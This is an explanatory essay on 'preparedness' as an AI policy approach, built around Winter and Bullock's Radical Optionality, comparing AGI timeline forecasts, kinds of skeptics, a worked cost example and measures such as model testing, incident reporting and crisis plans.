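# Preparedness as common ground between AI risk skeptics and people worried about AI

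## What does "preparedness" mean in AI policy?

Preparedness, or readiness, is an approach to AI policy in which a government builds expertise, ways of getting information and response plans now, and leaves open whether to restrict AI later. Its supporters want officials to hire people who understand AI and to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They also want officials to find out what AI companies know about the dangers of their own products, and to decide in advance who would act, and how, if a danger turned out to be real. For now, they would mostly hold off on binding rules, which are legal requirements for how companies build, test or release AI, backed by penalties.

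The fullest statement of the idea is *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation where Christoph Winter is director and Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. Optionality means keeping future choices open, including the choice to regulate heavily or to stop. The paper starts from four assumptions: that AI could plausibly bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years; that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to handle them; that a technology with large military uses will end up under some government oversight whatever anyone prefers; and that the institutions to do the overseeing take years to build. Winter and Bullock would hold off on rules because the uncertainty is so deep, but they would not delay other preparation, because of the time it takes to build institutions.

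Advocates of preparedness want more of what political scientists would call state capacity, which is the staff, skills, money, equipment and legal authority a government needs to carry out a task. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), a short announcement of the essay, lists institutions, information channels and legal authorities. In practice, that means better pay and faster hiring for technical staff, protection for company employees who report dangers, and more money for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and usually have no power to regulate. It also means information powers, the legal authority to make companies report, disclose or give access.

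The "radical" part concerns money. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on such measures, because they think even a five percent chance of improving so large a transition would repay the cost many times over. A reader can reject that arithmetic and still accept a more modest version of preparedness, which requires only the view that the measures are cheap compared with what they might prevent. Winter and Bullock also see preparedness as provisional. If progress in AI levelled off, most of what they propose would become redundant, and if grave dangers appeared, they accept that real regulation might follow.

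In AI policy, preparedness concerns what governments are able to do, but some AI companies use the word for their own safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company will apply when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. Such a document covers one company's conduct, and the company can rewrite it.

### Waiting, regulating and halting

In its announcement of a talk on preparedness titled *Radical Optionality*, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center placed most answers on AI regulation near one of two poles, "do nothing" and "regulate today". Preparedness falls between them. A third alternative, halting AI development, goes further than regulating today.

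People who favour waiting would leave AI to the market and existing law. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", with government confined to enforcing the laws it has and helping industry set voluntary standards. A proposed ten-year bar on state AI laws was in line with this approach, but the US Senate struck it from a budget bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. An AI company might hardly notice the difference between waiting and preparedness, since neither brings many new rules. Under preparedness, however, officials recruit, test and collect information in the meantime. Winter and Bullock expect officials who have not done this to regulate clumsily and too harshly if they later have to. They also object that the ten-year bar would have reduced the country's options by removing state rules without adding federal ones.

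Others want binding rules now. The usual example is a licensing system under which a company could develop only AI systems it had already shown to be safe, much as the US Food and Drug Administration must approve medicines before companies may sell them. The case for this assumes that preventing harm is easier than repairing it and that regulators can foresee the harm correctly. Winter and Bullock think regulators seldom do. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the comparison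 somewhat overstates the problem, but changing a threshold written into the statute would still have required a new bill.

A halt would go further, for example through an international treaty banning the development of frontier models. Its supporters argue that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this logic but dispute how it applies to AI, because they expect authoritarian states to continue the research and think powerful AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

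A typical preparedness measure looks almost clerical. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies building the most advanced AI systems report the results of their safety tests and the steps they took to protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimated that this would require about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A reporting requirement is still compulsory, even if it doesn't restrict how a company builds or releases a model, and regulation skeptics dispute whether reporting rules will stay separate from rules that do.

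### How far apart the forecasts are

How much people value preparation depends partly on when they expect to need it. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work, which many in the field call artificial general intelligence (AGI). People usually give their timeline as a median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance of AGI.

The estimates are hard to compare because forecasters have different things in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data. That review shows the spread of estimates, as do the philosopher Toby Ord's essay in Forethought's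 *Broad Timelines*, Lee's (2026) Korean comparison of forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, and Asterisk's joint essay of November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic (January 2025) | AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things | 2026–27 | Forethought |
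| Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* (November 2025) | Strong AGI | 2030 | Asterisk |
| Thomas Larsen, *AI 2027* (November 2025) | Strong AGI | 2033 | Asterisk |
| Eli Lifland, *AI 2027* (November 2025) | Strong AGI | 2035 | Asterisk |
| Toby Ord (2026) | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | Forethought |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Forethought |
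| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) | AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 | Lee |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

Two groups of writers have come to represent the ends of this debate. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and others wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. By strong AGI they mean systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and that do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The scenario was not a confident prediction for 2027, though newspapers often reported it as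 one. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the group's organisation, the AI Futures Project, reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2027 at the end of 2022, and the end of 2030 in January 2026. Three months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he and Lifland moved their medians about a year and a half earlier because AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

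Even forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon can span a wide range of dates. As Ord points out, Kokotajlo's median of 2030 came with a one-in-ten chance that such AI would arrive within about a year and a one-in-ten chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's own 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to do so. They separate three stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned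 their buildings and management around production lines. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could gather experience on real roads. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* side disputes the analogy in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that advanced AI, once it exists, will not spread slowly.

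AI capabilities have advanced quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their coding about four times as fast, up from 1.25 times the previous September. The AI Futures Project, which collected these figures in August, suspects they are somewhat high. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that nearly every group of forecasters had expected slower progress over the 18 months to October than occurred, and that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off.

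That record is evidence against the view that capabilities would stall. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a new breakthrough should therefore not make readers doubt them. Their position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how fast businesses and institutions change, not test scores, could settle the matter.

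### Two kinds of skeptic

People use the word "skeptic" for two separate doubts. Forecast skeptics doubt that AI will soon match people or cause a catastrophe. Regulation skeptics distrust government control of AI, however soon they expect advanced AI to arrive. A person can hold either doubt, both or neither. Unlike forecast skeptics, the concerned think advanced AI may come soon and could cause catastrophe.

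Narayanan and Kapoor are forecast skeptics, though they dislike being called AI skeptics and write in their newsletter that their view would count as skeptical only in the Silicon Valley bubble. They write in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that as new high-stakes uses of AI appear, "we can and must regulate them", as financial authorities did when they introduced trading curbs after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. But they oppose licences for building models and bans on releasing them openly, which they think governments could not enforce without increasingly harsh controls.

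Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence is coming soon, but he considers most current proposals for governing it premature. He would rely on private bodies to set and check standards at least as much as on government, though his approach still needs a competent public office to supervise them.

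Thierer is skeptical of regulation and probably also doubts how far AI will advance. Winter and Bullock argue that skepticism of regulation typically depends, at least tacitly, on the second doubt, because few people would leave a technology as militarily important as nuclear weapons to the market. This is their inference about a school of thought and may not fit every member. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland hold neither doubt. They expect strong AGI within about a decade and want the law to require openness from the companies building it.

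The categories overlap in places. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the job market slowly, yet he thinks its dangers in cyberattacks and biology justify government limits on what companies may sell. In their reply to him, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that slow change in the job market does not rule out these dangers, since an attacker can do harm with a tool before organisations adopt it.

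Forecast skeptics and regulation skeptics respond to different evidence. Faster progress in AI may change a forecast skeptic's mind, but it won't necessarily persuade a regulation skeptic, whose objection is to the government. We therefore can't infer from a forecast skeptic's support for preparedness that a regulation skeptic will accept it.

In a short restatement of the strategy, Bullock (2026) acknowledges versions of the two main objections to it. Regulation skeptics object that officials with staff, information and legal powers will find reasons to use them, turning preparedness into regulation by stealth. People worried about AI object that preparing takes the place of acting, so that binding rules arrive after the danger does.

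## Why might people with opposed forecasts support the same preparations?

Winter and Bullock give the fullest answer to this question. They argue that anyone who accepts all four premises introduced earlier should support preparedness, regardless of when they expect advanced AI or whether they think it will turn out well. Many people reject at least one premise, though, including some who are worried about AI.

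### The four premises and who rejects them

Winter and Bullock's first premise is that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution, could arrive within ten years. They don't defend this premise, because others have debated it at length. In his own restatement, Bullock extends the period to about 15 years and writes that he won't try to persuade readers who are certain such AI will not arrive in their lifetimes. He is writing for everyone else, including people who see "even a small chance" of it. Someone who puts the chance at 3% would ordinarily be called a forecast skeptic but can still accept the premise and follow the rest of the argument.

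Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify. They expect AI to have an effect on the scale of electricity's, which might count as transformative, but they expect it to take decades. They also argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of AGI risk are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. People who believe that can't say whether the chance is small or large. They might back the same measures, but they would need other reasons.

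A forecast that AGI is far off can weaken the case for preparing even if the forecast is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues group forecasters by their views and describe what each view implies for policy. People who expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s have reason to build capacity steadily. Those who think deep learning, the method behind current AI, will hit basic limits and who expect AGI in the 2050s or later have reason to focus on narrower AI systems and avoid the costs of preparing too much.

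Winter and Bullock support their second premise, deep uncertainty, by pointing out that even the developers of an AI system may not know at first what it can do. Institutions are also bad at anticipating exponential growth. For more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts in his essays *Situational Awareness* that the US government will inevitably take over building the most advanced AI in a secret project like the Manhattan Project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. Amodei thinks the risks have become clearer since 2023 and 2024. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that their form was unclear then, so early legislation could easily have created pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore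 supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices.

By mid-2026 Amodei believed that the risks "are clearly here". He had concluded from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, that frontier models endanger cybersecurity, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He now wants compulsory testing and a government power to block the release of unsafe models. He writes that the earlier measures, which he describes as preserving optionality, "are not enough". His company has a commercial interest in what the rules say, but his reasoning is a fair challenge to Winter and Bullock, because one danger can become clear while AI as a whole remains deeply uncertain.

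The premise that some government oversight is unavoidable relies on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Winter and Bullock add that detailed rules on those weapons would have been foolish before anyone was developing them. How well the comparison supports oversight of AI therefore depends largely on whether AI today is more like nuclear weapons before or after their development began.

Adam Thierer and others who favour permissionless innovation reject this premise, or at least its practical importance. A regulation skeptic could also accept it but take "some oversight" to mean military contracts and export controls, which don't obviously require a civilian body that tests every frontier model. Winter and Bullock's best reply is that a group of AI companies might write better safety standards than any government could, but would have no legal power over a member that ignored them.

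The last premise is that capacity takes years to build. Governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share results, and write legal powers that are both flexible and lawful. Winter and Bullock expect that governments that start only when the dangers are unmistakable will be too late for a proportionate response. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects the government to improvise an enormous project once it grasps what is happening, which Winter and Bullock compare to a student staying up all night before an exam.

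The same premise can also count against readiness. If capacity takes five years to build and dangerous AI arrives in two, the capacity comes too late. Sarma and colleagues accept that much institutional preparation would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and they treat this as a reason to hurry. Someone who takes those timelines seriously might reasonably prefer measures that work sooner.

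In a preview of the essay's website, Winter and Bullock listed a further assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. Their announcement of the essay leaves it out, so people who expect AI to end badly can accept the shorter list. But the four remaining premises only support building capacity, and don't show that governments should hold off on rules in the meantime.

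Winter and Bullock's case for holding back on regulation relies on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually brought a net benefit in the long run. They concede that it is almost as rough as the precautionary rule they reject. Someone with a more pessimistic rule of thumb could accept all four premises and still want rules now, or could argue that early restrictions are the better way to keep options open. Because the case for building capacity has a different basis, people who agree on it may still disagree about holding back on rules.

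### Measures that suit any forecast

Other writers have reached similar conclusions by asking which policies they would still be glad of if their forecasts turned out wrong. A no-regret measure is one that is worth its cost whichever forecast is right. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, an issue of the newsletter he writes alongside his work as a co-founder of Anthropic, listed four things he had argued for on these grounds:

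- independent organisations that measure and test AI systems;
- better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy;
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation;
- stronger security at the leading AI companies.

All of these would help, he wrote, whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

Clark recommended no-regret measures, but he wrote that they would "almost certainly not" be sufficient in the case that worried him most, the arrival of powerful AI at the end of 2026 or in 2027. On such short timelines, a government might need measures it would regret if the forecast proved wrong. One was compulsory testing by outside bodies before a company releases a model, which would slow development and could provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047. Another was security so strict that it made life miserable for staff at AI companies, who might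 abandon it if the danger did not appear.

His list also shows that people can regret a measure for reasons unrelated to timing. More chip factories and power stations speed up AI development, so supporters of a halt would regret them on any timeline. A forecast skeptic may welcome them as ordinary industrial policy, and so may someone who expects AGI next year but wants to stay ahead of China.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish investments that are "robust across scenarios" from those that are "timeline-contingent". The robust investments are useful whenever future AI arrives and however it is designed. They include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, methods for tracking their progress and forums for international coordination. The timeline-contingent choices include strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if timelines are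 short, and a wait-and-see approach to job losses, which makes sense only if they are long. Sarma and colleagues compare readiness with military planning. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter enormously, without first agreeing on how probable it is.

In 2022, Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued that most of the right actions are the same on any reasonable timeline, setting aside extremes such as one year versus a hundred. He thought further work on forecasting AGI was less valuable than people supposed, since researchers had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility. Similarly, the 2025 essay *Enough about AI timelines* argues that an intervention is probably too fragile to work on if every small change in the forecasts can upset it.

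Brundage's list of actions that suit any timeline included careful risk assessment, coordination between AI developers, bringing competent people into government and getting serious AI regulation started. Winter and Bullock work from the same principle but would mostly postpone regulation. Knowing that a policy doesn't depend on timelines therefore isn't enough to decide whether it should be a preparation or a rule.

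There is also a good argument that timelines matter. A measure that takes eight years to put in place comes too late if AGI arrives in four. Doubling the chance of AGI in the next ten years also roughly doubles what a government should be willing to spend on a measure that helps only if AGI arrives by then. Two people can therefore agree to fund a testing institute and disagree by a factor of ten about how much money it should get.

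Brundage later changed his mind about forecasting for a more political reason. He still thought many policies didn't depend much on the exact timeline, but he had come to think that most policymakers won't act unless they see a problem as urgent, and he pointed to the many warnings about pandemics before COVID. This is a practical problem for any alliance with forecast skeptics, who may agree that a measure is sensible but see no reason to do it this year.

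People also disagree about how much to spend. In the version of their essay that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 456*, Winter and Bullock ask governments to spend "an extraordinary amount" on optionality ("almost unlimited" in their April preview). Clark supports all their recommendations and agrees that the costs are modest compared with the potential benefits. Sarma and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that evaluation teams and technical staff would remain useful even if transformative AI didn't arrive until 2050, but warn that pointing to an unlikely catastrophe can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, and that money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. The no-regret argument plausibly justifies hiring a few hundred experts, but not unlimited spending on them.

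### Agreeing without sharing a reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreement between people who don't share a theory "incompletely theorized." Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes judges who agree on the outcome of a case, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Such agreements are common outside courts too. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of protecting endangered species. People who think we have duties to nature, people who care about stable ecosystems, and people who hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine can all vote for the same law.

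Preparedness can attract support from people who want nearly opposite things. Winter and Bullock compare Aschenbrenner with Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer who wants to avoid a future in which governments develop AI centrally and in secret. A government with good information and qualified staff would run Aschenbrenner's project better. It would also be less likely to need such a project, because it would have choices other than a sudden takeover of AI development.

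Other groups would need their own reasons to support readiness. Bullock tells AI companies that public demand for regulation may surge, and they would then prefer a government able to regulate competently. He tells people who want strict rules now that readiness doesn't go far enough for them but is still better than the status quo. Winter and Bullock also argue to this second group that an international treaty against frontier AI, or a moratorium on building data centres, has no realistic chance in the near future, so supporters of either should back readiness while they keep campaigning.

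Supporters of strict rules have a stronger reason to want capacity, which is that rules need people to enforce them. In the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the risk that Europe's precautionary approach leads to regulation without the expertise to enforce it. Someone who thinks Europe is right about the rules therefore has good reason to want it to hire the experts, and this argument for readiness doesn't involve waiting.

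In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI. They were worried about a split between people who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who study the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. They proposed that the two groups set aside their theoretical dispute and cooperate on particular policies, which they argued makes sense when the dispute is hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. As a precedent, they cited the scientists who built support for the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, in part by largely agreeing on concrete policy goals. As a warning, they cited nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 produced a caricature of the field, which in their view lost a chance to influence policy as a result.

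Their proposal applies only partly to preparedness. Both of their groups wanted governments to do something about AI and disagreed over what to do first, whereas regulation skeptics often want governments to do less. Some forecast skeptics would also dispute that the problem is urgent, and urgency was one of the two conditions for setting the theory aside. The analogy fits an alliance between people worried about AI and forecast skeptics like Narayanan and Kapoor better than one with libertarians.

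Sunstein also describes a less reliable sort of agreement, in which people accept a general principle and leave its application open. Almost everyone opposes murder, for example, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators often could create regulatory agencies only by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", which left officials outside the agreement to decide what the words meant. The Legal Theory Lexicon entry on the subject (2004), part of an online guide to legal ideas, warns that such agreements can conceal large disagreements about particular cases.

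Agreement that "governments should be prepared" is of this looser sort. A vote to give a testing institute a stated budget and list of tasks is closer to what Sunstein's judges do when they settle one case at a time. Winter and Bullock write that optimists and pessimists may disagree about how to use the capacity when the time comes but should agree on building it. That is reasonable if people think they have about an even chance of winning that later argument. A regulation skeptic who expects to lose it has less reason to help build the capacity.

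### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far agreement can stretch and what breaks it. It is purely illustrative, and no study supplies the numbers. Suppose a serious danger from AI arrives soon with probability p and, if nobody has prepared, causes a loss of L = 1000. A government can do one of three things. Waiting costs nothing up front. Readiness costs c = 5 and cuts the loss by e = 50%, because officials notice the danger earlier and respond better. Rules now cost k = 100, mostly in benefits that people lose or receive late, and cut the loss by f = 80%. The expected cost of each choice is its price plus the chance of danger multiplied by the loss that remains:

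- Waiting: pL = 1000p
- Readiness: c + p(1 − e)L = 5 + 500p
- Rules now: k + p(1 − f)L = 100 + 200p

Readiness is better than waiting when 5 + 500p is less than 1000p, which means p is above c/(eL) = 5/500, or 1%. It is better than rules when 5 + 500p is less than 100 + 200p, which means p is below (k − c)/((f − e)L) = 95/300, or about 32%. Readiness is therefore the best choice when p is between 1% and about 32%.

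| Chance of danger soon | Waiting | Readiness | Rules now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 7.5 | 101 | Waiting |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 110 | Readiness |
| 20% | 200 | 105 | 140 | Readiness |
| 50% | 500 | 255 | 200 | Rules now |

Two people who put the danger at 2% and 30% disagree by a factor of 15, yet both should choose readiness. Neither needs a precise estimate, only confidence that the true figure lies in the range where readiness is the best choice. Someone at 50% would prefer strict regulation but would still choose readiness over waiting if regulation were politically impossible. Winter and Bullock make this case to supporters of strict regulation.

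The range depends on the stakes. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1000, all else equal, readiness is best only from 0.1% to about 3%, and anyone whose p is higher should want rules immediately. This is awkward for the "radical" part of *Radical Optionality*, since the enormous stakes that justify lavish spending on readiness also justify early rules. Winter and Bullock answer that the potential benefits are enormous too, so rules that delay them would cost far more than 100. If k rises in proportion to L, the upper limit barely moves. People who disagree about that cost will disagree about rules even if they share the same p.

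Amodei argues, roughly, that officials now know enough to target rules at specific dangers. If better targeting cut the cost of rules from 100 to 50, the upper limit would drop from about 32% to 15%.

So far the example has assumed that readiness works as its supporters intend. Regulation skeptics expect it to lead to rules whether or not anyone needs them. Clark supports the proposals but also doubts the assurance that these powers don't lend themselves to abuse, because a sufficiently motivated government can tend to find a more forceful version of a power than its drafters intended. Suppose there is a 30% chance that readiness brings on the rules anyway. That adds 30% of 100, or 30, to its cost, raising c to 35. Readiness then beats waiting only above 35/500, or 7%, and beats rules only below 65/300, or about 22%.

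People worried about AI instead expect officials to keep studying the danger and use their powers late. Suppose readiness then cuts the loss by 20% instead of 50%, while its cost stays at 5. It is better than waiting if the forecast probability is above 5/200, or 2.5%, and better than rules if the probability is below 95/600, or about 16%. Readiness is still the best choice over a fairly wide range of forecasts if only one of the two corrections is made, but not for any forecast if both are.

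| Assumption | Readiness beats waiting above | Readiness beats rules below |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness works as intended | 1% | 32% |
| 30% chance that it brings on rules | 7% | 22% |
| Officials use it late | 2.5% | 16% |
| Both | 17.5% | 11% |

With both corrections, the probability of the loss would have to be above 17.5% for readiness to beat waiting and below about 11% for it to beat rules, which is impossible. Waiting is best up to 12.5%, and rules are best above that. For readiness to be the best option at any probability, it must cost less per unit of protection than rules do (c/e < k/f). In the original example, readiness costs 10 per unit and rules cost 125. With both corrections, readiness costs 175. The size of the loss doesn't affect this comparison, so higher stakes can't make readiness the best option if it costs more per unit than rules.

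The last result is harsh because it counts the unwanted rules as a drawback and leaves out any harm they prevent. A regulation skeptic might accept that. But if these rules worked as well as deliberately adopted ones, readiness would cut the loss by 80% in the 30% of cases where rules follow and by 20% in the rest, or 38% on average. It would then be the best choice from about 9% to about 15%. The two objections partly offset each other, since a government that slides into regulation early can't also be too slow to act. Both apply in full only if the early rules are bad and the useful action comes late.

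Even in the harshest version, readiness compares better with waiting for people worried about AI than it does for skeptics. At a 50% chance of danger, the expected loss is 435 with readiness and 500 with waiting, so someone who can't get rules should still accept readiness. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is 75 with readiness and 50 with waiting, so a forecast skeptic should vote against readiness.

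## What would a prepared government have that it lacks now?

The worked example gave readiness a single price, but in practice a government would adopt separate measures, which differ in how much they cost AI companies and how easily a later government could drop them. Winter and Bullock recommend the first six measures in the table. The other two, a record of who owns large computing clusters and a set of crisis plans, come mainly from writers who worry about sudden emergencies.

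| Measure | What the government gains | What companies have to do | How easy it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hiring | Staff who can judge what companies tell them | Nothing, though they face a rival employer | Easy, but experts who leave are hard to replace |
| In-house model testing | Its own evidence of what a model can do | Give access, often before release | Easy while access is voluntary |
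| Incident reporting | Early notice of accidents and near misses | Write reports and share sensitive details | Needs a repeal if a law requires it |
| Whistleblower protection | Warnings that managers might not pass on | Refrain from punishing staff who report dangers | Needs a repeal, and nobody can take back what staff have disclosed |
| Outside evaluators | More testing than officials could do alone | Open models and records to auditors | Harder once an industry depends on the work |
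| Security at AI companies | Less risk that a rival steals a model | Possibly spend heavily and work more slowly | Standards are easy to drop, but companies can't recover the money |
| Tracking of large computing clusters | Knowledge of who could train a frontier model | Declare where their chips are | Easy to stop, though the records remain |
| Crisis plans with named lead agencies | A known chain of responsibility | Supply contacts and join exercises | Easy, since a neglected plan soon goes out of date |

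How easily a government can undo a measure depends mostly on the measure's legal form. An agency can end a voluntary programme, but only Congress can repeal a US statute, and it passed just 27 bills that became law in 2023. Regulation skeptics therefore have reason to prefer voluntary programmes, while people worried about AI have reason to distrust them because one administration can dismantle what the last one built. Watney raises this danger in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, an essay on his plans as head of public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving.

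### How the measures work

Winter and Bullock think hiring matters most. Companies can pay AI experts many times a government salary, and government recruitment is slow. They want governments to employ more experts than today's rules require, so that trained staff are in place if officials suddenly need them. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, points out that US agencies can already appoint experts directly and borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. They can also set up a reserve of specialists under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Marsh concedes that extra talent could do harm if it helped bad regulation pass or helped the executive take sole control of the AI industry, though he considers this a minor worry.

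Model testing is fairly cheap. The US body that does it is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Watney estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million a year, and attributes the lack of one to inertia and low political interest. Winter and Bullock estimate that CAISI's British counterpart has roughly ten times its funding. They want Congress to write CAISI into law, which would make it harder to abolish, although some people doubt that a permanent testing body would stay out of regulation. Watney would add an "observatory" that uses very large amounts of computing power to test how far the strongest models can go on dangerous tasks under controlled conditions, so that society has longer to strengthen its defences.

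Transparency rules make companies publish information so that academics and journalists can check it, while reporting rules make them send it confidentially to an agency, which allows more detail. Near misses are particularly useful to report because they reveal a weakness before it harms anyone. UK Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, found that Britain's energy regulator could ask operators about near misses but operators had no duty to mention them. The committee wanted to make notification compulsory. Watney suggests an AI equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without punishing anyone. California has required companies to report incidents since January 2026, and New York's requirement begins in January 2027. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues,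 2026) objects that such laws assume an official recipient who can trace, contain and repair whatever a company reports.

Whistleblower protection helps a government learn what companies don't disclose. Most staff at frontier companies work under California law, which protects people who report illegal acts. The state's 2025 AI law extends this to reports of catastrophic risk, but only for employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Winter and Bullock think the bigger gap is the lack of protection for people who report dangers that break no law. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, and a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning. A bill from the Republican senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells an agency about a "substantial and specific" danger. Such protection would burden companies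 slightly, since they might face more frivolous lawsuits, and a badly drafted law could help employees leave with trade secrets.

Outside evaluators are independent organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, that test models alongside the companies. Winter and Bullock want governments to subsidise them and, later, to require audits of whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. They admit that audits burden companies somewhat more than reports do.

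Better security would protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can delay releasing a dangerous model, but the delay achieves much less if a foreign government has already copied the weights. Winter and Bullock favour voluntary standards that companies would have to meet to win federal contracts, like the Defense Department's existing cybersecurity requirements. Marsh accepts that data centres built to withstand a state's spies would greatly reduce theft, but he lists them among policies about which he has low confidence, partly because strengthening the US position in a race could make an agreement with China less likely.

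Marsh is confident that a government could track computing clusters. He proposes a registry of AI chips above some level of performance, listing each chip's location and owner. Intelligence agencies could find many clusters abroad because data centres are large and run hot, and the Defense Production Act would probably let officials collect the information on domestic ones. Some conservatives objected when the Biden administration used that act to require safety reports, and they might object again. Marsh also wants a plan ready for refitting data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones, which he estimates would take a few thousand trained installers and auditors. He wants to make a future US–China agreement verifiable, which a regulation skeptic could reasonably see as preparation for a restriction.

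Crisis plans settle in advance which agency leads and whom it calls. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID, officials built their networks of contacts during the crisis instead of before it, according to Chatham House research cited by Mengesha and colleagues. Naming a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis would cost very little. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) also proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what they would do in various imagined crises. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act as promised could lose a financial bond. Mengesha expects little of this to happen unprompted, because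 a few companies would pay for a response that benefits everyone.

Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. They accept that a government facing a catastrophe might need to shut down an AI system quickly, but they think the US government appears to have abused such powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. A government that adopted only their measures would be much better informed, but not much better able to order anyone to stop.

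### Why risk registers miss AI crises

The standard way for governments to decide what to prepare for is to list possible disasters, score each for likelihood and impact, and plan for those with the worst combined scores. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment that uses this method. It contains 95 risks, including flooding, national power cuts and an unknown pandemic disease.

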